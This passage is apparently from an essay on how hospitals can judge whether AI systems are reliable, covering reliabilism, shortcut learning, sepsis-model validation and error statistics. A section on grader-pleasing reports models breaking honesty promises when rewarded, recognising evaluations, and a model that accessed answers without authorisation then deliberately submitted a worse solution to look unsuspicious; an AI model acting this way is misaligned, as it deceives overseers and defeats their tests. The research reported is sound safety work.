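Truetemp's surgeon is in a much better position than Truetemp, because he presumably tested the device before implanting it. If it was right to within a degree in 1,000 trials and now gives 104, he can infer that the temperature is probably about 104. This is an ordinary argument from evidence, and an internalist can accept it even though it doesn't mention how the device works. If the surgeon told Truetemp about the device and showed him the results, Truetemp would have the same reason to believe his thoughts about the temperature.

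Norman and Truetemp therefore lack evidence that they are reliable, and they could get it without learning how their beliefs arise. A hospital with a documented record of a system's performance already has such evidence, so Norman's case is not an objection to the hospital relying on the system.

Someone can also have evidence that a source is reliable when it isn't. Beddor describes Renée, whose experiences all come from a demon bent on deceiving her. Many philosophers judge that she is justified in believing what she seems to see, even though her perception is unreliable. Similarly, a hospital might buy an AI system after reading a seemingly careful validation report that the vendor had faked. Some reliabilists would say that the hospital's beliefs about its patients are unjustified but that the hospital isn't to blame for them. Beddor compares such cases to driving at 61 miles an hour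 in a 60 zone while a broken speedometer shows 59. The driver is speeding but has a good excuse.

A deployer wants a system to be reliable and wants evidence that it is, but can learn about its reliability only through that evidence. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make this point about anyone who has to act. Nobody can stipulate that a piece of software is reliable, as a philosopher can with Norman.

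A nurse may see an alert for high sepsis risk without having been told anything about the system behind it. On Goldman's theory, she is justified in believing the alert if believing such alerts is a reliable process. For an internalist, it depends on what else she knows. Usually she has some reason to trust the alert, unlike Norman, because she knows that hospitals tend to test their equipment, and she may have seen earlier alerts turn out to be right. If she had found the tool online and knew nothing about who made it, she would be in Norman's position, however good the tool was.

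Even a nurse with good reason to trust the hospital may not know which patients the system was tested on, so she may rely on an alert for a child when the tests covered only adults. The hospital can easily fix this, without explaining each alert, by telling her how well the system performed and on which patients.

Some philosophers think a good record is not enough to justify belief. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable sources can pass on information, but that people gain knowledge only through reasons they can reflect on. On this account, language models reliably transmit claims that people have already justified. If professionals accept correct answers without trying to understand them, their beliefs become less justified, and fewer people will be able to check the claims that everyone else relies on.

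The worry about checking is serious even for a reliabilist, because the known outcomes used to test a system often come from experts. The worry is a reason to keep enough experts who understand the subject, but it doesn't show that a particular doctor should ignore a well-tested warning. Hila also allows for people who can't assess a claim directly, saying they should consistently assess how reliable its source is. A hospital does this when it studies a system's record. Not every opaque system merely passes on what people have already justified. The network that predicted sudden cardiac death, for example, used a pattern that cardiologists had not described.

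### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has spent more than a decade adapting reliabilism to computers. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) gives the current version of his theory, computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system gives outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, used and maintained the system in line with a range of "reliability indicators". Durán stresses that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not just a past record. The record is then evidence of that tendency.

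He sorts the indicators into three types.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, testing, data handling, error treatment | Developers compare a model's forecast of a disease with what happened to earlier patients |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and accepted science built into the system | The drug-search system BenevolentAI uses a map of known links between diseases, genes and drugs |
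| Social construction of reliability | Scrutiny and debate by the relevant communities | Scientists argue over a drug that BenevolentAI proposed for COVID-19 |

The indicators can also count against a system. Durán's example of technical failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, and the machine had cryptic error messages and no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm.

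In the debate over the COVID-19 drug, outside scrutiny revealed a problem that BenevolentAI's accuracy and built-in biology had not. The system had picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, but critics objected that the drug might block part of the body's defence against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The team that had used BenevolentAI accepted limits on when its answer held and used the debate to improve the system.

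To show that accuracy alone doesn't justify belief, Durán describes a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, and the network was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently learned something from the real labels. Durán says that however accurate the network was, it gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because it had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

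He is surely right to distrust the network, but his reason is hard to reconcile with his own definition. If its outputs were true 95% of the time over an appropriate range of people, it would seem to count as reliable. The indicators could be evidence about whether a measured accuracy will hold elsewhere. Then 95% on one collection of photos is weak evidence, since there is no known reason why faces should reveal criminality. Alternatively, a fit with accepted science could be a separate requirement. But then the cardiac network would have started at a disadvantage because it found something new, even though it did well in tests in two countries. The first reading seems better, and it is also more useful to a deployer.

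### Objections and a recent extension

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), an earlier medical version of the theory, argued that explanation tools can't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program produces a heat map of what influenced an opaque model's output, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the heat map, because the second program is opaque too. This is a good objection to trusting after-the-fact explanations merely because they look convincing. It has much less force against readable models, and researchers can test explanation tools.

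The paper is also inconsistent about whether reliability requires transparency. It presents computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency, but calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable.

Several commentators doubted that the theory could replace transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma replied that some had mistaken it for a fixed procedure. They explained that people can add indicators, such as a measure of how uncertain a system is about each answer, and that different combinations support different degrees of trust. They had never meant to give a complete list or a ranking. That is a fair reply to the charge of rigidity, but it gives little help to a hospital whose indicators conflict, for example when a model tests well but makes no medical sense. Durán's 2026 chapter also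 leaves that question open.

Another problem, which Paul Humphreys raised and Durán acknowledges, is that some serious errors are too rare to affect a system's overall score. A dosing program that is right 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if its errors are fatal. Ramón Alvarado objects that people need some knowledge of a system's inner workings to know what kinds of error to expect, so outside evidence can't fully replace transparency.

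Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic theory and extend it. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, including how that person interprets the output, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one user but not for another. One of their examples is a robot that helps police search for dirty bombs. If its screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly believe a contaminated laboratory is safe.

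A deployer should therefore test how often doctors who read a model's output end up with true beliefs, which the model's accuracy on stored data doesn't show. The Taiwanese trial was better evidence of this because it included the doctors' responses.

Schmidt and Blatt also think the required success rate should rise with the stakes. They use a well-known philosophical example about a person who remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. Many people would say she knows it will be open if little depends on depositing a cheque this week, but are inclined to say she doesn't know, and should check, if missing the deadline would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect what somebody knows. A deployer doesn't have to settle that, because people on both sides can agree that the stakes affect how much evidence to gather before acting. Durán and Jongsma would add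 that being justified in believing something doesn't by itself make it morally right to act on it.

Finally, most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certifiers. Developers would give them a "construction model", which lists the main design choices and components, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This addresses part of Alvarado's objection, since certifiers would need some information about how the system works inside. It would also help the nurse who knows nothing about her alerts, because a certificate from a body she has reason to trust is evidence of reliability. But the certificate would help only if it covered her patients.

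### Reliable over which cases?

As a simple measure of reliability, Buijsman uses the proportion of true beliefs among all the beliefs a process produces. Someone has to decide which cases to count. He argues that if every possible input counts, virtually every AI system is unreliable.

A program that names the object in a picture will name one even in meaningless static, which is what most possible arrangements of pixels are, unless it can decline to answer. Realistic photographs can fool it too. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on vehicles turned to different angles. It was perfect on ordinary views but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, mistaking a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Today's systems may do much better on unusual poses, but any object they name in static will still be wrong.

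Buijsman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can get a justified belief from an AI system, since many work well on the cases they are usually given. So reliability must be relative to some smaller set of cases.

Defining the process more narrowly, as "believing this program about upright vehicles", leaves no obvious place to stop narrowing. Suppose somebody multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. If the process is "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2", it is perfectly reliable, which is ridiculous. Goldman noticed in 1979 that a process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

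Buijsman proposes to keep the process broad but limit the cases used to measure its reliability. The limits depend on the particular belief. If a program says that a picture shows a hammer, the relevant cases are those with inputs similar to the actual picture in which the program says "hammer" or there really is a hammer. He also requires that the program's success on these cases not be an accident, and suggests that its training can explain why it isn't.

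He mentions one existing way to measure similarity. For inputs x and x′,

distance(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ,

where the sum runs over all the features k, such as income and age, and mₖ is how much feature k typically varies. Suppose that incomes typically vary by $20,000 and ages by 10 years. Two loan applicants who differ by $10,000 and five years are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 apart. Dividing by mₖ stops income from swamping age merely because its numbers are larger.

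The proposal handles some cases well. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that programs for classifying gender from photographs were about 99% accurate for white men, but as little as 65.3% accurate for the group they classified worst. Buijsman would judge a program's answer about a white man mainly by its accuracy on similar faces, so a user could be justified in believing it. The same user might not be justified in believing the program's answer about a Black woman, even if its overall accuracy were high. The proposal also correctly rules out the multiplication trick, because adding gives wrong answers to similar problems such as 2 × 3 and 3 × 3.

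The limit on content makes a large difference when applied to the San Diego ECG results. The model's reliability over all patients was 95.3%. For the belief that a patient will have a dangerous heart rhythm within a year, the relevant cases per 10,000 ECGs are the 220 that the model flagged and the 316 real cases that it missed. It was right about 64 of these 536, or 12%. A flag clearly doesn't justify that belief. But it isn't obvious that the missed cases belong in this calculation. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how often flags are right, which was 29% of the time. The missed patients matter more when there is no flag.

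Similarity between inputs also raises problems. A tiny change to a picture of a yellow bus can make a program label it an ostrich, so even an ordinary photograph may closely resemble images that the program gets wrong. Buijsman therefore counts only plausible changes, but which changes are plausible depends on the setting. Hardly anyone has a motive to alter a hospital's X-rays to cause a wrong answer, while fraudsters have a strong motive to disguise their transactions.

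Similar inputs can also mean different things at different times. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a sudden purchase of garden equipment could be a useful sign of credit card fraud. The sign stopped working during the pandemic, when many honest customers bought garden equipment too. A purchase in 2020 could look exactly like one in 2019, so a measure of distance between inputs wouldn't separate them. Buijsman cites this example but leaves the question of time open. He also gives no rule for how wide the range should be, saying only that it should be reasonably large but not too large.

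His proposal is therefore incomplete as a theory of justification, but it helps a deployer know what to ask for. Anyone who claims that a system is reliable should specify which outputs, kinds of input, place and period the claim covers. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows why the place matters. IBM presented it as more objective and accurate than human cancer specialists. But when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement, according to Durán. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but those hospitals could not assume that its American record applied to their patients.

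## Judging whether the system could have learned the task

Testing an AI system on local patients takes time and money, and a good result can still mislead people who haven't looked closely at the data behind it. It therefore makes sense to ask early whether the system could have learned the task at all. Kahneman and Klein trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough and the expert has had enough practice with good feedback. For an AI system, the roughly equivalent questions are whether its inputs contain stable information about the outcome and whether its training and feedback reflected the outcome that matters.

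### What to ask for

There has to be a valid cue for the system to use, but nobody has to be able to name it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't require a nurse to name hers either. The network that predicted sudden cardiac death plausibly had a valid cue, because it wouldn't be very surprising if a recording of the heart contained warning signs that cardiologists had missed.

The cues can also be weaker than a human expert would need. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where few borrowers default and the signs are faint, but formulas are better than loan officers at predicting which ones will. But weak cues limit how accurate any system can be. If a developer reports 95% accuracy on a task where everyone else finds only faint patterns, the hospital should suspect a mistake in the data.

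Kahneman and Klein also list what people need to build a useful formula, including the right variables, an outcome they can measure reliably, plenty of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Building a useful neural network requires much the same, except that developers often let the network find the variables itself. This is convenient, but it can also lead the network to use variables that nobody intended.

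A buyer can put these questions to a developer. "Labels" here are the recorded answers from which a system learns.

| Question | What would answer it | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could these inputs plausibly reveal the outcome? | Research on the subject, and the results of simple formulas on the same inputs | Nobody can suggest a link, but the reported accuracy is very high |
| Does the link hold elsewhere and later? | Tests at other sites and on more recent cases | Accuracy drops sharply at a new site, or nobody has tried one |
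| Do the labels record the outcome that matters? | An account of who labelled the cases, and how | The label is a stand-in, such as an arrest for a crime |
| Did cases with different labels come from the same places? | A list of data sources, broken down by label | All the positive cases came from one source and all the negative ones from another |
| What did training reward? | A description of the scoring, and an expert review of answers that scored well | Experts would reject many of the high-scoring answers |

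Even good studies can have trouble with labels, as the cardiac network's researchers did with differences in hospital record-keeping.

### A face classifier with no credible cue

The criminal-face network that Durán criticised is a good case for these questions, because the answers to most of them are bad even though its developers took real precautions.

Wu and Zhang (2016) collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or visible scars. Of the four kinds of classifier they tried, the best was a neural network, which correctly labelled 89.5% of the photos as criminal or non-criminal. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is its AUC ("area under the curve"), which was 0.954. This means that for a randomly chosen criminal and non-criminal, there is a 95.4% chance that the network gives the criminal the higher score. Wu and Zhang had expected to refute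 the old idea that a face reveals character, but they took the result as evidence for it.

The researchers knew critics might suspect overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and learns nothing general. To rule this out, they ran a test with random labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. They argued that if overfitting explained the original result, the classifiers would have done well on random labels too.

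This control shows very little. Wu and Zhang measured accuracy on photos that they had held back from training, and nobody can predict random labels on new photos better than chance, so the result would have been close to 50% whatever the network had learned from the real labels. Random labelling also breaks every connection between the label and the photo, including the shape of the face, the camera, the lighting and the expression, so it can't show which of these the network had used.

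The photos of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the internet, while those of the 730 criminals came from the police. Of the 730, 330 were from wanted notices and the rest were from a city police department. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that the source of a photo therefore always matched its label. Any consistent difference between police photos and internet photos would have helped the network score well.

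To show how easily this can happen, Bowyer and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on a study by Hashemi and Hall, which had reported 97% accuracy. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one public collection and 1,721 ordinary photos from another, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It was 95.86% accurate on the rest. Then they ran it on 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected hardly anyone to have a conviction. It classified 63% of these people as criminals.

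So a classifier can score high on this task without any information about criminality. That doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network did so. Some of their checks count against the simplest version of the criticism. They cropped out the background, evened out the brightness, and added visual noise to hide any traces of particular cameras. With the most noise, the network's accuracy fell to about 77%, still well above chance. Their three simpler classifiers scored between 79% and 84% using only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which shouldn't depend on the camera.

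But the position of a man's mouth does depend on whether he is smiling. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a university course, makes this its main objection. People usually choose photos for a company website to make a good impression, but police don't choose ID photos for that purpose. Wu and Zhang reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners, so one would expect these differences if the non-criminals were smiling slightly.

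Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling but not for subtler differences in expression. They added that their Chinese colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed but not smiling.

That probably doesn't help them much, because a relaxed expression also reflects the occasion of the photo rather than the structure of the face. They also conceded that they could not control for social class, and guessed that doing so would lower the accuracy.

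The labels were also a problem because they recorded convictions, which are courts' decisions. The critics at Calling Bullshit cite research suggesting that juries convict unattractive defendants more often, so a network trained on convictions might learn which faces get convicted rather than who commits crimes. Wu and Zhang later called their acceptance of convictions as the truth "a serious oversight" and strongly opposed any practical use of their classifiers.

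Bowyer and colleagues think nobody could build a working version, but they describe a fairer test. Researchers could use pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photo. If a network still scored 90%, the result would be much harder to dismiss. A hospital can similarly ask the developer to report a system's accuracy separately for each source of data.

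### Shortcuts in medical images

Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. A system gets the right answers by using a feature that happens to go with the outcome in its data, and it fails when the feature and the outcome no longer occur together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical case from 2018, in which Zech and colleagues found that a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

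Recognising the hospital helps if pneumonia is much more common among one hospital's patients. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 of A's show pneumonia but only 10 of B's do. A network that recognises only the hospital could give every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the network will rank them correctly 57% of the time. In another 42% of cases, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.78, which might look respectable for a difficult diagnosis.

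The network would be useless to a doctor at either hospital, since she already knows which hospital her X-rays come from. Holding back some of the X-rays for testing wouldn't expose the problem, because they would come from the same two hospitals. Testing within each hospital would expose it, because the AUC would drop to 0.5, the same as guessing. A test at a third hospital would probably expose it too. The cardiac network's results in San Diego are reassuring partly because a shortcut that depended on the habits of Swedish hospitals would be unlikely to work in California.

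### When training rewards pleasing the grader

Language models can learn shortcuts that exploit how their answers are scored. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader is easy to fool or measures slightly the wrong thing, training rewards answers that only look right. This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, because the feedback, like the typhoid doctor's, is quick and plentiful but encourages the wrong habits.

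It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has learned to do what its grader approves of or what its developers intend, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some harmless habit, such as using double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. None of the documents describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the researchers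 calculate

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double),

where R is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sides with the leadership. For many of their results the researchers convert the shares to log-odds, so that a habit that is already almost universal can still register a change.

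Stating the grader's preference in the model's instructions would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise that as a test. In one example, a model identified the stated preference as a trap and chose the leadership's option instead. The researchers also checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

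They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, though the strength of the trend varied. The models' preferences between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

The most worrying result came from a task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time, about as often as before this training. When the documents instead described a grader that rewards honesty, it broke the promise only 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what the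 grader supposedly rewarded.

These were unfinished versions without safety training, and the tests covered only coding, so the results don't show how a released model would behave in a clinic. But newer models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

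A model that has learned to predict what graders want may be harder to fix than one that has learned an ordinary shortcut. Developers of the pneumonia network could add X-rays from many more hospitals until recognising the hospital stopped helping. Adding more varied tasks does less against a model that predicts graders well, because it will score well on the new tasks too. A hospital that wants a language model to write discharge summaries should therefore ask what the graders checked. It is a good sign if they compared each summary with the patient's records, but the model may have learned only to sound professional if that was all they rated.

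### Where the comparison with human experts fails

An AI system is easier to test than a nurse. Someone would have to follow her for a year to collect a few hundred of her hunches, while researchers ran the cardiac network on more than 250,000 ECGs. They can also run a system again with one detail changed, or give two copies of it opposite information, which nobody can do with a person. Because researchers can test a system so extensively, its training history matters less than a nurse's does as direct evidence of skill. They still need that history to work out which tests would be informative, since the face classifier and the pneumonia network both did well on tests that shared the flaws of their training data.

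AI systems can also spread the same mistake more widely than people do. If a radiologist tends to misread a certain kind of shadow, a colleague may catch the error, but when every hospital uses the same network, a second opinion from another copy will repeat it. Language models are a partial exception because they can answer the same question differently each time. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers found that models' errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. Asking a model several times might therefore reveal some of its errors. But Kinne objects that the researchers measured consistency on tasks with known answers, which leaves open how models do in messier settings. Repeated questions also seem unlikely to reveal an error that comes from a shortcut, because the shortcut would still be there each time.

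Human skill is uneven, as Kahneman and Klein emphasise, but people can usually guess roughly where it is strong and where it is weak. A radiologist who can spot pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays can almost certainly spot it in another's. Medical licensing relies on this kind of inference, because an exam tests a few skills and the public assumes that doctors who pass also have the others. People could not safely make the same inference about the pneumonia network. An AI system's high exam score is much weaker evidence than a person's about anything the exam didn't cover.

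Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use either. If a model behaves well because it has learned that graders reward good behaviour, its test results are mainly evidence of how it behaves in situations that resemble grading. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. The limitations it listed included the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and that their capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

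In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

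If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. The reviewers were considering much worse outcomes than a wrong diagnosis, but a hospital that relies on a language model's test results has the same problem on a smaller scale. The problem matters much less for a network that takes in one X-ray and returns one score, since it has no evident way to tell a test from a real patient.

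## Measuring how often the system is right where it will be used

Even if a hospital is satisfied that a system could have learned the task, it still has to find out how often the system is right about the hospital's own patients. This takes six steps, and their order matters because people who have already seen the results can usually find a definition of success that fits those results.

1. Fix the decision that the system will inform, and what would happen without it.
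2. Define a correct answer.
3. Choose test cases that match the intended use.
4. Set the acceptable error rates.
5. Run the test.
6. Keep measuring after launch, with rules for switching the system off.

### The decision and the alternative

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) points out that many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep doing this. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), AI could help in at least three ways: it could assist the radiologists, replace one of them, or sort the mammograms into those that need one reader and those that need two. A good result for one of these uses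 is weak evidence that AI will do well in the others.

How accurate a system needs to be also depends on what people would do without it. In a large Swedish trial, two radiologists working without AI missed about one in four cancers, so a screening method that misses one in five would be an improvement. Without a sepsis alert, nurses and doctors would have to notice the illness themselves, so even a correct alert is useless if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

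### What counts as a correct answer

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

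Much of the gap probably came from the definition of a correct answer. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh's criticism was that Epic had measured something hospitals and patients don't much care about, not that it had made a mistake in its analysis.

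The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) by the Michigan definition and flagged 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The length of follow-up can matter just as much. Kelly and colleagues tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. The system caught 91% of the cancers that radiologists had found at that screening. When cancers that appeared over the next 39 months were included, it caught 54%, and the first human reader caught 44%. Both figures for the system are correct, but a hospital could choose the worse system if it compared one developer's figure for cancers found at screening with another's figure that included later cancers.

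When a system gives many answers about the same patient, its measured accuracy can also depend on whether it is evaluated once per patient or once per answer. Epic's second sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated it both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. First they gave each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one. Then they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

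The first method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms from early in a sepsis patient's stay. Most patients without sepsis also go home within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. The second result is closer to what a nurse who has to respond to every alert will experience. The first method might still be useful to a hospital that only wants to put patients on a watch list once per stay.

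### Cases from the place of use

Epic released the second model in 2022, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems after each had made that adjustment. The new model performed better than the old one at every site, but its performance still varied a lot between sites.

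| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions and sepsis tends to start later in the stay.

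These figures also leave out some of the patients who most needed help. Epic advises against using the score during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital should ask what happens to such patients, because the model doesn't cover them.

The first model stayed in use after its faults were discovered. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 test in two county emergency departments, concluded that random alerts would have done as well as the first version on some measures.

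When a system is already in use, its output can affect the results it is tested against. In the four-site study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so some predictions could have counted as correct because of the alert itself. The researchers were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new model arrived. At the Boston hospitals, the model ran in "silent" mode, so no clinician saw its scores. This avoids the problem, and a hospital can usually do it for a few months before launch.

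If a hospital has test cases in different proportions from those it expects in real use, it can weight the results to match, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends. Suppose half the test cases come from the emergency department, where a system is wrong 2% of the time, and half from the wards, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The raw error rate is 6%. If 90% of real cases will come from the wards, the expected error rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%. This works only if the test includes enough cases of every kind.

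### When most positive results are false

The proportion of sick people in the test matters most for rare conditions. Suppose a disease affects 0.5% of the people tested, and a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 100,000 people, 500 have the disease and the system flags 450 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 healthy people, which is 4,975. So only 450 of the 5,425 positive results are true, or about 8%. In general,

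share of positives that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is another word for the base rate.

Developers often test on collections in which sick people are heavily overrepresented, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of cases. If half the people in the test had the disease, the same system's positive results would be right 95% of the time. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but a doctor who expected 95% of positive results to be right and found that only 8% were would reasonably feel misled.

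As with the cardiac network's flags, a positive result like this could still justify a second, cheap test, because it indicates about 17 times the average risk.

### Setting the limits before the test

Engineering cannot determine how many errors are acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the choice to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will still die on the road. Experts set aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours through decades of deliberation.

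A hospital usually needs at least two limits, because a missed cancer and a needless recall do different kinds of harm. It also has to check what each limit allows in practice. Kelly and colleagues decided in advance that Google's system would pass if its sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points below the first reader's. Its specificity was 94.3%, against the first reader's 95.2%, so it passed easily. But it would have flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, up from 4.8%, an increase of nearly a fifth. A system could have roughly doubled the number of false alarms and still passed. Kelly and colleagues warn that small drops in specificity can hide large relative increases in false positives.

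### What an error-free test supports

A system that gets every test case right could still have an error rate above zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit on that rate.

Call the true error rate *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

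When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

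The same arithmetic applies to tests in which people try to provoke a language model into harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one about once in every 174 prompts, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would get through a test of that size without a harmful answer 59% of the time. Showing by testing alone that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion standard would take about three billion runs without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests proving mathematically that most of a program is correct and testing only the rest, but nobody can do that for a judgement such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour.

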